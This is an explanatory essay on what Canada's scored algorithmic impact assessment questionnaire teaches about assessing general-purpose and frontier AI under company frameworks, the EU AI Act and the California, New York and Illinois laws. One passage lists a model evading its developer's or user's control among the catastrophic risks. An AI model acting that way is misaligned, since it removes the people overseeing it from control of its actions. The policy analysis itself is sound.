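# What government algorithmic impact assessments teach about assessing general-purpose and frontier AI

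## Government questionnaires and frontier model assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured review, usually a questionnaire, of how an automated system may affect people. An organisation carries it out before using the system. Canada's federal government runs the best-known scheme. Since 2020 its departments have had to answer a long, scored questionnaire before they let software make, or help an official make, a decision about someone's benefits, permit or legal status. Departments must meet stricter requirements for systems with higher scores.

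A newer group of assessments applies to companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies first wrote their own rules for judging when a model needed stronger safeguards. The European Union then passed legislation, followed by California, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The new rules raise difficulties that Canadian officials have faced for several years, such as grading a risk before anyone has seen it happen and relying on answers from the body under review. Canada's experience therefore offers some evidence of how well the newer rules are likely to work, though the two kinds of assessment differ enough that not every lesson will carry over.

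### Where algorithmic impact assessments came from

Governments used impact assessments for other purposes long before they applied them to algorithms. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study how a major project would affect the environment and report the findings in an Environmental Impact Statement. Privacy impact assessments later applied a similar process to personal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a version of them, the data protection impact assessment, for high-risk uses of personal data.

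The AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, adapted the idea to government software in April 2018. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, modelled their proposal mainly on the environmental statement. They conceded that these statements had not solved environmental degradation, but credited them with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about complex science. They found data protection assessments less suitable because organisations do not have to share them with the public, outside researchers have no built-in role, and the assessments give the people affected no procedure for challenging the result.

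To fill the gaps they saw, they proposed that before acquiring a system, a public agency should publish its definition of an "automated decision system" and disclose the system's purpose, reach and timetable. The agency would then assess the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and plan how outside researchers could examine it once it was running. The public would comment on these disclosures. People who thought the assessment inadequate, or the system unfair, could challenge the agency, and the agency would renew the assessment periodically.

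Reisman and her co-authors wanted agencies to assess a system before signing a contract, when the public and elected officials have the most leverage. They also wanted the requirement to cover systems that agencies acquire without an ordinary purchase. The data analysis company Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council.

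In March 2019 Jane Philpott, then President of the Treasury Board (the part of Canada's federal government that sets administrative rules for departments), launched the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Government of Canada's announcement, *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019), presented the directive as a guide to transparent and accountable use of AI. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), the rules took effect on 1 April 2019 and departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply.

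The Directive applies to administrative decisions, meaning decisions by a public body that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency because of the statute that created it. Systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt until the department significantly modifies them.

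The Directive relies on a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. In the October 2025 version, a department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about the measures it has taken to manage that risk. The risk questions cover the reasons for automating, the algorithm, the decision, the data and the possible effects on people's rights, health and finances. The answers produce one of four impact levels, from Level I (little to no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The level determines some of the department's obligations, including the type of peer review it must arrange and how much humans must be involved in the decisions.

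Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, when they check that their first answers still describe what they built. They publish the final version on a government website. The AI Now proposal and the Canadian scheme both include self-assessment and publication, but they differ on public comment. The Canadian tool's instructions set no comment period, and the questionnaire covers consultation through four scored questions about whom the department spoke to and what it heard.

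### Models without a fixed use

The whole Canadian questionnaire assumes that someone can name the decision the software will make, which nobody can do in advance for a general-purpose model. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks and that other organisations can build into products its developer never planned. American legislators use the near-synonym "foundation model". California's statute, in the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines it as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)). A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The state laws identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

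The organisation that trains such a model is its developer, or "provider" in the EU's terminology. The organisation that puts a system to a particular use is the deployer. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks American state legislation, said this distinction was what made California's law new, since earlier bills had mostly targeted businesses that use AI tools on their customers. A Canadian department running an automated system is a deployer. It is also the developer if its own staff trained the model, but not if it buys access to a commercial one.

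Under the state laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so a developer can deploy a model that no deployer, in the sense above, has used yet.

Officials in a department that uses a commercial model to summarise visa applications know who the applicants are, how an error would harm them and which official reads the summary. The developer knew none of this on the day it released the model, when the same model might also have gone to a bank checking for fraud, a student revising chemistry and a programmer who connected it to a company's servers. California's definition of "deploy" allows for this range because it covers making a model available for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, each of which can give the model new uses. If a developer lets anyone download the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and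 that determine its outputs), it may never learn what most people do with them.

A developer knows something about how its model will be used. It chooses what to train for, can forbid some uses, and can monitor traffic on its own service. California requires it to state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use when it releases the model. But a statement of intended uses gives much less detail than an account of the people a particular decision will affect, so the frontier regimes ask developers mainly about what a model can do and what severe harm could follow.

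### The frontier regimes

The oldest of these regimes is the frontier safety framework, a voluntary document in which a developer explains how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company typically defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability (such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon), and says what stronger safeguards it will apply when a model reaches one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. Each framework covers only the company that wrote it, and except where the laws described below apply, the company can change it whenever it likes.

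The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models, including harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

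The Act leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code writes one framework for the whole company and a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The Model Report is the risk assessment that the company sends to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show another way of meeting them.

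California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislature built on what companies were already doing. In the AGORA copy of the act, it found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted frameworks, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

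Any developer of a frontier model must now publish a transparency report when it releases the model or a substantially modified version of it. Large frontier developers, which the statute defines by revenue, must also publish a framework and comply with it. In their transparency reports, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

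The statute defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Wrongly refused visas, the sort of harm the Canadian questionnaire is meant to catch, fall well outside this definition, even in large numbers.

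**New York.** *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal summary, reports that the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the law close to California's SB 53, and the definitions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* match SB 53's almost word for word. As in California, large developers must produce a framework and transparency reports, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, a phrase SB 53 lacks. Developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will administer the law. The law does not bind anyone until 1 January 2027, the effective date given in the New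 York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It is the third such state law and the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act generally applies from 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers start on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

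The transparency report clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not specify a 2028 start date, so the duty appears to begin in 2027. Large developers must use the report to summarise the assessments they made under their frameworks, but Illinois does not require those frameworks until 2028. This gap may matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

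Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws together form a de facto national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine) or an emerging patchwork (Levi and colleagues). The first description fits the assessment itself better, since the three statutes share a definition of catastrophic risk and a list of ten topics that a framework must address. Their differences are mostly outside the assessment, in audits, filings and deadlines for reporting incidents.

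### Four questions for both kinds of assessment

A Canadian questionnaire and a developer's risk report look very different, but readers can ask the same four questions about both. One is what each assesses, whether a system doing a known job for known people or a model that may end up doing thousands of jobs. Another is how each estimates risk, whether by adding up points or by testing what a model can do and comparing the result with a threshold.

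A department describes its own project and a developer describes its own model, so the value of either document depends partly on whether anyone else can check it. It also matters which safeguards the result requires the organisation to add, who can make it add them, and whether any result would stop the system or model from going into use.

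## How Canada's questionnaire turns answers into an impact level

Canada's tool estimates a system's risk by assigning points to many of a department's answers, and the total determines the system's impact level. The Government of Canada publishes the scoring rules, and departments publish their answers with the points beside them, so an outsider can recalculate the total.

### Points for risk and points for managing it

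The 65 risk questions fall into six areas. Their points add up to the raw impact score, which can reach 169.

| Risk area | What the department describes | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, clients, public scrutiny, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built and configured it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning, use of protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
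| Decision | The kind of administrative decision involved | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, sources, bias | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

The data area can add slightly more points than the impact area, and together they account for 107 of the 169 points. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) draws on interviews with two of the Treasury Board officials who maintain the tool. Kaye reports that their team sets each question's points by judging its significance relative to the other questions. Kaye mentions no attempt to check these expert judgements against harms that earlier systems caused.

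Another 41 questions cover what the department is doing about the risks. Their points make up the mitigation score, which has a maximum of 77. Up to 10 points come from consultations, and up to 67 come from measures such as bias testing, audit trails, privacy protection and a way for clients to challenge a decision.

### From points to a level

The tool combines the two totals into a "current score". If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score. If it is 80% or more, the current score is the raw score minus 15%. A department therefore needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points to get the deduction.

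The score then becomes a percentage of 169. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

A system with a raw score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, falls in Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the score drops by 13.5 to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II, where the department faces lighter duties. With 61 mitigation points, there is no deduction and the system stays at Level III.

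Extra mitigation changes the score only if it takes a department across that threshold. A department with 61 mitigation points gets the same result as one with none, and going from 62 to 77 brings no further reduction. The deduction changes the impact level only for systems just above a boundary. A system needs a raw score of roughly 86 to 99 to drop from Level III to Level II. With a raw score of 110, it would stay in Level III even with perfect mitigation.

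The deduction does not depend on whether the measures address the risks that produced the raw score. A department could consult nobody, lose all ten consultation points and still get the full deduction if it scored well enough on audit trails and privacy. Those measures would be a poor substitute for consultation if the system's main risk is that its designers have misunderstood the people it affects.

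One passage in the guidance seems to contradict this. The Government of Canada says that each level has its own required measures and that "their implementation does not alter the impact level assigned to a project." Only a new assessment with updated information can change the level. On a strict reading, the raw score alone would set the level, and the system with 90 points would stay at Level III whatever its mitigation score.

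It more probably means that a department cannot lower its level just by carrying out the measures that the level requires. It has to complete the questionnaire again, and its new mitigation answers may then earn the deduction. On this reading, the current score sets the level. This fits the rest of the guidance better, because otherwise the 15% deduction would have no purpose. But the guidance never states outright which of the two scores is used to calculate the percentage, although the formula decides a department's obligations.

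### Unknown answers count as low risk

Departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they cannot know everything about the finished system. Under the guidance, if they don't know the answer to a question, they should select the option with the lowest score.

Suppose a system would score 90 if its designers knew all the facts, but 30 of those points depend on questions nobody can answer yet. If the department selects the lowest option for each of those questions, the system scores 60, or 36%. That puts it at Level II instead of Level III, with no change in the system or its safeguards. Another system could get the same score and level because its designers checked every answer and found the risks to be modest. A reader could tell the two apart only if the department had used its written answers to explain the gaps.

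The same instruction has the opposite effect on mitigation questions, where the lowest option is usually "no" and earns no points. A department that does not know whether it will have an audit trail gets no credit for one, whereas uncertainty about a risk counts in its favour. A cautious scheme would count both kinds of uncertainty against the department, scoring an unknown risk at the highest option until the department could show that a lower one applied.

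The guidance gives no reason for the rule. It may be meant to let departments finish the questionnaire early, since a highest-option rule would push many unfinished designs into Level III or IV. Departments must also redo the questionnaire before production, and for an ordinary government system most of the gaps should be filled by then. For example, staff automating a disability benefit will know by launch who the applicants are and how a wrong refusal affects them.

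Departments can answer a few of the questions by saying they do not know. In the version set out in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), staff can answer "unsure" on whether the training data represents the clients and whether biases in it could lead to discrimination, and "unknown" on the proportion of clients the system will cover. They must explain why in each case. These options would suit a department that buys a commercial model and cannot inspect its training data. The document lists no points, so it does not show whether answering "unsure" affects the impact score.

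Most of the questions about consequences have no such option. The department must describe the administrative decision and then rate its possible effects on rights, on equality and dignity, on health, and on economic interests, each on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". It must also state how long the effects could last and whether they are reversible.

A developer could not answer the first of these questions about a general-purpose model, because there is no single decision to describe. Under the lowest-option rule, it would rate the effects as small and brief. The decision and impact areas hold 60 of the 169 points, so a model that scored the maximum in every other area would have 109 points, or 64%. The lowest options add a point or two on some questions, but the model would need about 20 more points to reach Level IV. The rule would tend to lower the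 scores of the systems with the widest range of uses. A second questionnaire before release would not help much, since the developer still would not know how customers would use the model.

This is a thought experiment, because no government requires developers to put a frontier model through the Canadian form. But anyone assessing such a model must decide whether to treat an untested danger as absent, as present or as a reason to wait.

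### A pay assistant, answer by answer

Thousands of Canadian public servants have had unresolved pay cases, some caused by problems with the Phoenix payroll system. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), the department that handles the cases, designed an AI assistant for its compensation agents. The assistant compares an employee's account data with collective agreements, directives and other approved documents and recommends what to do, but the agent makes the decision. PSPC started with cases more than a year old about employees who had temporarily taken another position, and reported that agents' handling time for these had fallen by 22% on average.

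PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers the design phase. The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which was shorter than today's and had lower maximum scores. An earlier edition of the Government of Canada's guidance gives those maximums as 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation.

The raw score was 54. The project questions added eight points: three because the pay system is under intense public scrutiny, three because the clients are particularly vulnerable, and two because the project needed new policy authority. PSPC wrote that the system would not automate any decisions, and the questions under the decision heading added no points.

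Questions about impact added 15 points. The department gave itself four because the assistant makes assessments that require judgement, two because it supports an officer's decision, two because the effects are "likely reversible" and one because they are likely to be brief. The remaining six came from five ratings of how badly the decisions could affect people and the environment. PSPC chose "little to no impact", worth one point, for four of them and "moderate impact", worth two, for health and well-being.

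The other 31 points, more than half the total, came from questions about data. Using personal information, drawing on several sources, taking input from a connected device and linking to other IT systems each added four points. Analysing audio, text, images and video added six. The score for this system therefore depends far more on where its data comes from than on what could happen to an employee.

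PSPC earned 38 mitigation points, more than the 36.8 it needed for the 15% deduction. An earlier version of its assessment had also qualified, with 37. The deduction lowered PSPC's score from 54 to 45.9, which the tool rounded to 46. That is 37% of 126, and the original 54 would be 43%. Both percentages fall in Level II, so this assessment doesn't show which score sets the level.

The arithmetic is correct, but some of the answers behind it are strange. PSPC justified the "moderate" rating for health by saying the assistant would spare agents dull work and improve their job satisfaction, so a benefit to staff added a point of risk. For economic interests, it chose "little to no impact" and wrote about cost savings and faster resolution of cases, but didn't mention employees whose pay the assistant gets wrong. It addressed errors under another question, noting that agents can check the assistant's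 analysis and that the department can amend an incorrect transaction.

PSPC also received four risk points because the system would interface with other IT systems, but it gained a mitigation point for saying that its information would stay in a closed system with no connection to any other. Without that point it would have had 37 mitigation points, still enough for the deduction. PSPC answered "no" when asked whether clients would have a recourse process to challenge a decision, although the guidance lists recourse as a requirement at every level. The only effect on its score was the loss of some mitigation points.

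An employee at Employment and Social Development Canada, the department responsible for employment insurance, completed the questionnaire twice for what looks like the same project. A machine learning model sorts old benefit claims by whether recalculating them would raise, lower or not change the payment, so that officers can close the claims that wouldn't change. Neither assessment earned the deduction. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the earlier document, gives a raw score of 27 and Level II, while the later one, which has the same title, gives a raw score of 30 and Level I.

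A higher score produced a lower level because the questionnaire's maximum score had risen in between. On the later scale of 126 points, the earlier score of 27 would be only 21%. The answers had changed as well. The employee first judged that the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points, and later judged that it was not. Had that answer stayed the same, the later score would have been 33, or 26%, which is Level II, and the department would have had to arrange a peer review.

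The explanations became less informative the second time. In the earlier document, the department estimated that people owed more would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900 if the model wrongly classed their claims as unchanged. The later document leaves out these figures. It uses the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer six questions, including why the system would have little effect on people's rights and why it would have little effect on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. None of this affected the score, because written explanations carry no points.

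### What happens when people fill these forms in

Two or three published assessments can show what goes wrong in particular cases, but not how the forms affect the people who complete them. Researchers have studied those effects in a classroom and inside a company.

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, gave 38 students an 80-minute exercise in an AI ethics course. Teams of three or four played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and one or two user representatives at an imaginary firm. Each team assessed a lifelike video chatbot using either Canada's questionnaire, Microsoft's, or one from the US Chief Information Officers Council, a body of federal technology officials. Half the teams assessed a version that would interview job candidates, and the other half assessed a general-purpose version whose users would decide what it was for. The students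 answered the same questions before and after the exercise.

After completing a form, half of the students picked a different value, such as fairness or safety, as the most urgent one for their product. The students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. They also assigned more responsibility to machine learning experts, and this increase was largest, at 0.42 points, among those who had used the Canadian form. Johnson and Heidari suspect that the form's detailed mitigation questions explain this. Johnson and Heidari did not test for statistical significance, and with 38 students split among three forms and two products, these differences are hints at most.

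The students tended to notice the issues their form covered. Microsoft's questionnaire prompted students to consider stereotyping. Five students who used it listed stereotyping as a main concern, and no other students did. This is encouraging for governments that want officials to think about a particular harm, but it also suggests that officials may overlook harms the form leaves out.

Several students who used the Canadian form could not work out how their answers produced the score, or what the score meant. One wanted to review a finished draft to see which other choices would have lowered the score. Another pointed out that many mitigation questions check only whether a procedure exists, so an organisation can earn the points by writing its own procedure to any standard it likes.

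The general-purpose chatbot caused more trouble, as Johnson and Heidari had expected. Students using each of the three forms found that parts did not fit, and those using the Canadian form were especially likely to report this. One of them thought its designers had pictured a single organisation both building a model and applying it in a particular field. Many students, whichever product they assessed, lacked the facts they needed and had to make assumptions. This was partly because the teams had only a paragraph about their product and no real colleagues to ask, but Johnson and Heidari argue that real teams would face similar gaps early in a project. Canadian departments first complete the form at that stage, so that is when the lowest-option rule matters most.

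Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, studied people assessing systems they had built. The researchers worked through 107 assessments with product teams at a large audio-streaming platform and interviewed eight employees, including engineers, product leaders and staff who helped teams with the process. The company's template had more than two dozen questions and no scoring formula like Canada's. Teams described in writing what could go wrong, what they had tested and what they might change.

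They named quite specific harms. A feature that compiled an artist's work left out artists with too few tracks. Recommendations could be worse in countries where the company had little data, and fraud checks could cut off genuine subscribers. Ashar and colleagues, who helped to run the process they were evaluating, report that the assessments led to better search and recommendations and less use of personal data. They did not measure how far harm to listeners or artists fell.

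After identifying a possible harm, teams often did not know what to do about it. For many harms they had no agreed metrics, and they had no baseline and no threshold for acting. Some had inherited old systems that nobody fully understood. Others depended on other teams' systems and could not see how the whole product would behave. Teams also had too little time and too few engineers for the tests, which competed with their other work. Several of their requests, including acceptable thresholds and a scorecard for setting priorities, resemble what the Canadian formula provides.

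In one study, students using a scored form found the numbers hard to interpret. In the other, employees using an unscored form did not know how serious a problem had to be before they should act. Neither study can show whether scored assessments prevent more harm than unscored ones, because neither followed the systems to see whom they harmed.

### Do the points measure harm?

A more basic objection to scoring is that the points may measure the wrong thing. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues distinguish harms from impacts. A harm is something a person suffers in particular circumstances, such as losing a home or being wrongly accused. An impact is a category that organisations agree to measure so they can compare projects and decide who must do what, and it can be a poor substitute for the harm itself.

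Algorithmic impact assessments draw on older kinds of impact assessment. An environmental assessor estimates how much a project will raise the level of a pollutant in a river, but may never measure the illness and ruined crops that people downstream care about. Regulators used risk assessments to set permitted levels of exposure to lead, and researchers later found that children exposed at those levels had suffered cognitive and behavioural damage.

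The most troubling case that Metcalf and colleagues discuss is a human rights assessment Facebook commissioned in 2018 of its role in Myanmar, where many people accused the company of contributing to the violence against the Rohingya minority. The consultants recorded one impact on the right to security: Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. Metcalf and colleagues point out that the assessment followed the accepted human rights categories but did not mention the crisis that had driven 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh.

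They also invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. An organisation that works only on lowering its measured impact can succeed without reducing the harm. In an older copy of Canada's online form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the impact level and all the scores appear on the same page as the questions. Staff can run it as often as they like, and their answers stay on their own computers unless they choose to publish them. Someone could therefore try different answers until the level dropped. The published documents contain no evidence that anyone has done so, and there are innocent reasons to revise an answer. But a change of three points was enough to move the employment insurance model to a different impact level.

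Following earlier Canadian critics, Metcalf and colleagues call Canada's scored yes-or-no form a particularly shallow kind of accountability, because a department can complete it without explaining how its system works or which measures its designers used. The criticism fits the form used for the earlier employment insurance document, which had no questions about the system's criteria or output. It is somewhat too harsh on version 0.10.0, which PSPC and the later employment insurance document used, because that version required departments to describe both in writing. The employment insurance documents also support the criticism in how they score harm. The earlier one estimates that a wrongly classified claimant would lose $300 or $900, which is the closest either document comes to a harm someone would feel. The department rated the economic impact as "little to no impact" and added one point,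 and it did the same in the later document, which has no such estimate.

Supporters of scoring can reply that a government with many automated systems needs a common scale. Without one, each department would judge the seriousness of its project in its own terms, and the central office could not easily tell which systems deserved attention. Dawn Hall, one of the Treasury Board officials whom Kaye interviewed, described the score as an important way to match the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. The score also makes those requirements automatic, so nobody has to persuade a reluctant manager that a Level III system needs stronger safeguards. The employees at the streaming platform, who struggled to get their own findings onto the schedule, would probably have welcomed automatic requirements.

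The argument about automatic duties is a strong one, because a detailed account of harm achieves little if nobody has to act on it.

 

The weaker part of the reply is its claim that scores are comparable. Two systems can reach the same total for unrelated reasons, one because it connects to many databases and the other because it can ruin someone's finances. Totals from different versions of the questionnaire can't be compared unless they are converted to percentages, and even then the underlying questions differ. Kaye adds that people can misread a score when a tool lacks proper documentation, which matches the confusion among Johnson and Heidari's students.

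The automatic duties also make Goodhart's problem worse. When a few points decide how much extra work a department must do, it has more reason to distort its answers than if the score were only for information. A government that ties duties to the score therefore has to put more effort into checking the answers than it would for a descriptive form.

Metcalf and colleagues accept that organisations need agreed categories before they can act, but ask that people with different expertise, including the communities affected, keep testing those categories against real harms. Some questions in the Government of Canada's 2025 text move in this direction. Departments must now say which clients would suffer the most significant negative effects, and rate what could happen to people the system wrongly includes or overlooks.

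Checking whether measurements still correspond to anyone's harm requires identifiable people. Employment and Social Development Canada could estimate the cost of a mistake because it had the old claims, knew how often its model was right and could work out what a claimant would lose. The developer of a general-purpose model has no list of claimants to consult before release, so it has much less evidence for this check.

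## Why assessing one use does not assess the model

Canada's Directive covers software only when it contributes to a decision. Under the Government of Canada's guide to the Directive's scope, a department must comply when a system summarises a client's information for an officer deciding whether that client is eligible for a program. It does not have to comply when staff use generative AI to summarise an unclassified news article for colleagues. The same model could write both summaries, but the department would have to assess only the first use.

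The guide's other examples follow the same principle. A chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers is in scope, but one that directs clients to government websites is not. Screening résumés and estimating whether a transaction is fraudulent are in scope. Brainstorming and drafting are out of scope when they do not affect anyone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Scope does not depend on how sophisticated the software is, so a simple rules-based tool needs an assessment if it replaces an officer's judgement, while a large language model used to draft a speech does not.

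Assessing a decision makes sense because officials know whom it affects and who is accountable for it. The rule also covers fairly modest kinds of help. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision, and it applies to a pilot as soon as the output contributes to decisions about real clients. But a department that completes the questionnaire for one decision has examined the model only as far as that decision requires.

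### One assistant in three offices

Suppose a government buys a chat assistant that runs on a commercial general-purpose model and gives it to three offices. The communications office uses it to summarise news and draft announcements. The benefits office uses it to summarise claimants' files for the officers who decide their claims. The immigration office uses it to polish letters telling people whether an officer has granted them a residence permit.

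The Directive requires only the benefits office to assess the assistant. Its staff must complete the questionnaire, where they would describe the claimants, the effects of a wrong refusal and the officer's role. The communications and immigration offices must still follow the ordinary rules on privacy and security.

After a few months, an immigration officer with a backlog starts pasting undecided applications into the assistant and asking for a draft letter. The assistant writes a refusal with reasons, and the officer finds the reasons sensible and sends the letter. Nobody has bought or upgraded anything, but the assistant is now helping to make an administrative decision.

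The scope guide covers this by requiring a department to treat an existing system as new if its scope or functionality changes in a way that could affect a decision. But the rule only works if someone notices the change. A manager would probably know about the guide's examples, which are an upgrade, a different group of clients, a related service and a different service, but may never hear that officers have started asking for the letter before making the decision.

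Some risks extend across offices. Suppose the model leaves out an important fact in one of every 200 file summaries, mostly when the claimant writes poor English or French. A benefits office with 10,000 files a year would get about 50 bad summaries and might put them down to ordinary error. If ten departments used the model this way, each would see only its own 50, but 500 people a year would be at risk for the same reason, most of them writing in a second language.

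All three offices also depend on one supplier. If the supplier changes the model, the assistant changes in every office, and if its service fails, they all lose the assistant at once. The benefits office may have planned to borrow staff from the immigration office during an outage, but the immigration office would be short of help at the same time.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that several Canadian departments, including Indigenous Services and Library and Archives Canada, have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot that runs on large language models and comes from the federal broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. Under the scope guide, giving a system to another department to run on its own service is a modification, so if each department used CANChat for decisions, each would have to assess its own use. The government would then have several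 assessments of CANChat in particular offices, but nobody would have to examine the failures those offices have in common.

### How much government AI lies outside decisions

The federal government published its first AI register in November 2025, and Das and colleagues analysed all 409 systems in it. About 86% of them (roughly 350) are for government employees, not the public. Many search, summarise, translate or draft, tasks that often fall outside the Directive.

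The 86% figure, however, is based on who uses a system, not on whether the system contributes to a decision. Officers, not claimants, use the model that sorts old employment insurance claims, and the department assessed it under the Directive. Another system highlights details for officers reviewing applications to the Temporary Foreign Worker Program. By contrast, a chatbot that only points people to websites is outside the Directive, even though the public uses it.

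Das and colleagues found that 21% of the systems in the register use personal information and that 24% of entries do not specify their data practices. Even if all the unclear entries involved personal information, more than half of the systems would not use it. Decisions about individuals nearly always require personal information, so a large part of the government's AI probably lies outside such decisions. But decisions about businesses may not require it, and none of the register fields that Das and colleagues describe records whether a system contributes to an administrative decision, so nobody can calculate from the register alone what share of systems do.

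The register is also incomplete. It leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products such as virtual assistants and spell checkers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). An assistant bundled with office software might therefore be missing, although staff can easily use such a tool for new purposes. Only 42 of more than 200 departments and agencies appear. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use in processing visas and permits, and could not tell whether the department had left it out or listed it under another name.

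They also found few completed impact assessments among the entries, and they cite a separate tracking project at Western University that found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Outsiders therefore have very little to read about most of these tools, though the 4% is not a compliance rate, since some of the tools may not have needed an assessment.

Microsoft supplies 46 of the registered systems, which may run on different models. The fields that Das and colleagues describe include the vendor but not the underlying model, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 46 would share a fault.

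### Assessing the model and the use separately

One remedy is to have the developer assess the model once for everybody and have each deployer assess its own use. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations, divides the work this way in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. It asks developers to test their models, publish the results and document the limitations, and says that people who build applications on a model still need to evaluate the risks of specific uses.

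Nicole Foster argued to Canadian parliamentarians that lawmakers should sort even general-purpose systems into high and low risk by context, because the same technology, such as visual search, can be either (testimony on openparliament.ca). Relying on context alone works well for a wrongly refused benefit, where the harm depends on what the office does with the output. It works badly for a fault that ten departments share, and worse for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because that person will not fill in an assessment of the use.

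The EU AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which is the product that someone builds around a model. The model's developer has one set of duties. If the product counts as high-risk, its provider and the organisation that deploys it have further duties. High-risk areas include employment, education, public benefits, law enforcement and migration.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. This resembles the Canadian focus on a named decision, except that the provider, rather than the department, describes the purpose.

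A general chat assistant could fall outside such a definition, because its seller can describe it as useful for everything without naming a specific intended use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close this gap. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly when those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertisements promote it.

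Under this reading, the company selling the assistant would have to accept the high-risk duties or state clearly in all its materials that customers must not use it to decide things like benefit claims. That seems sensible for uses nobody can list in advance, because it makes the company that profits from selling to everyone responsible for the uncertainty. However, the guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts. They also concern the system, not the model underneath.

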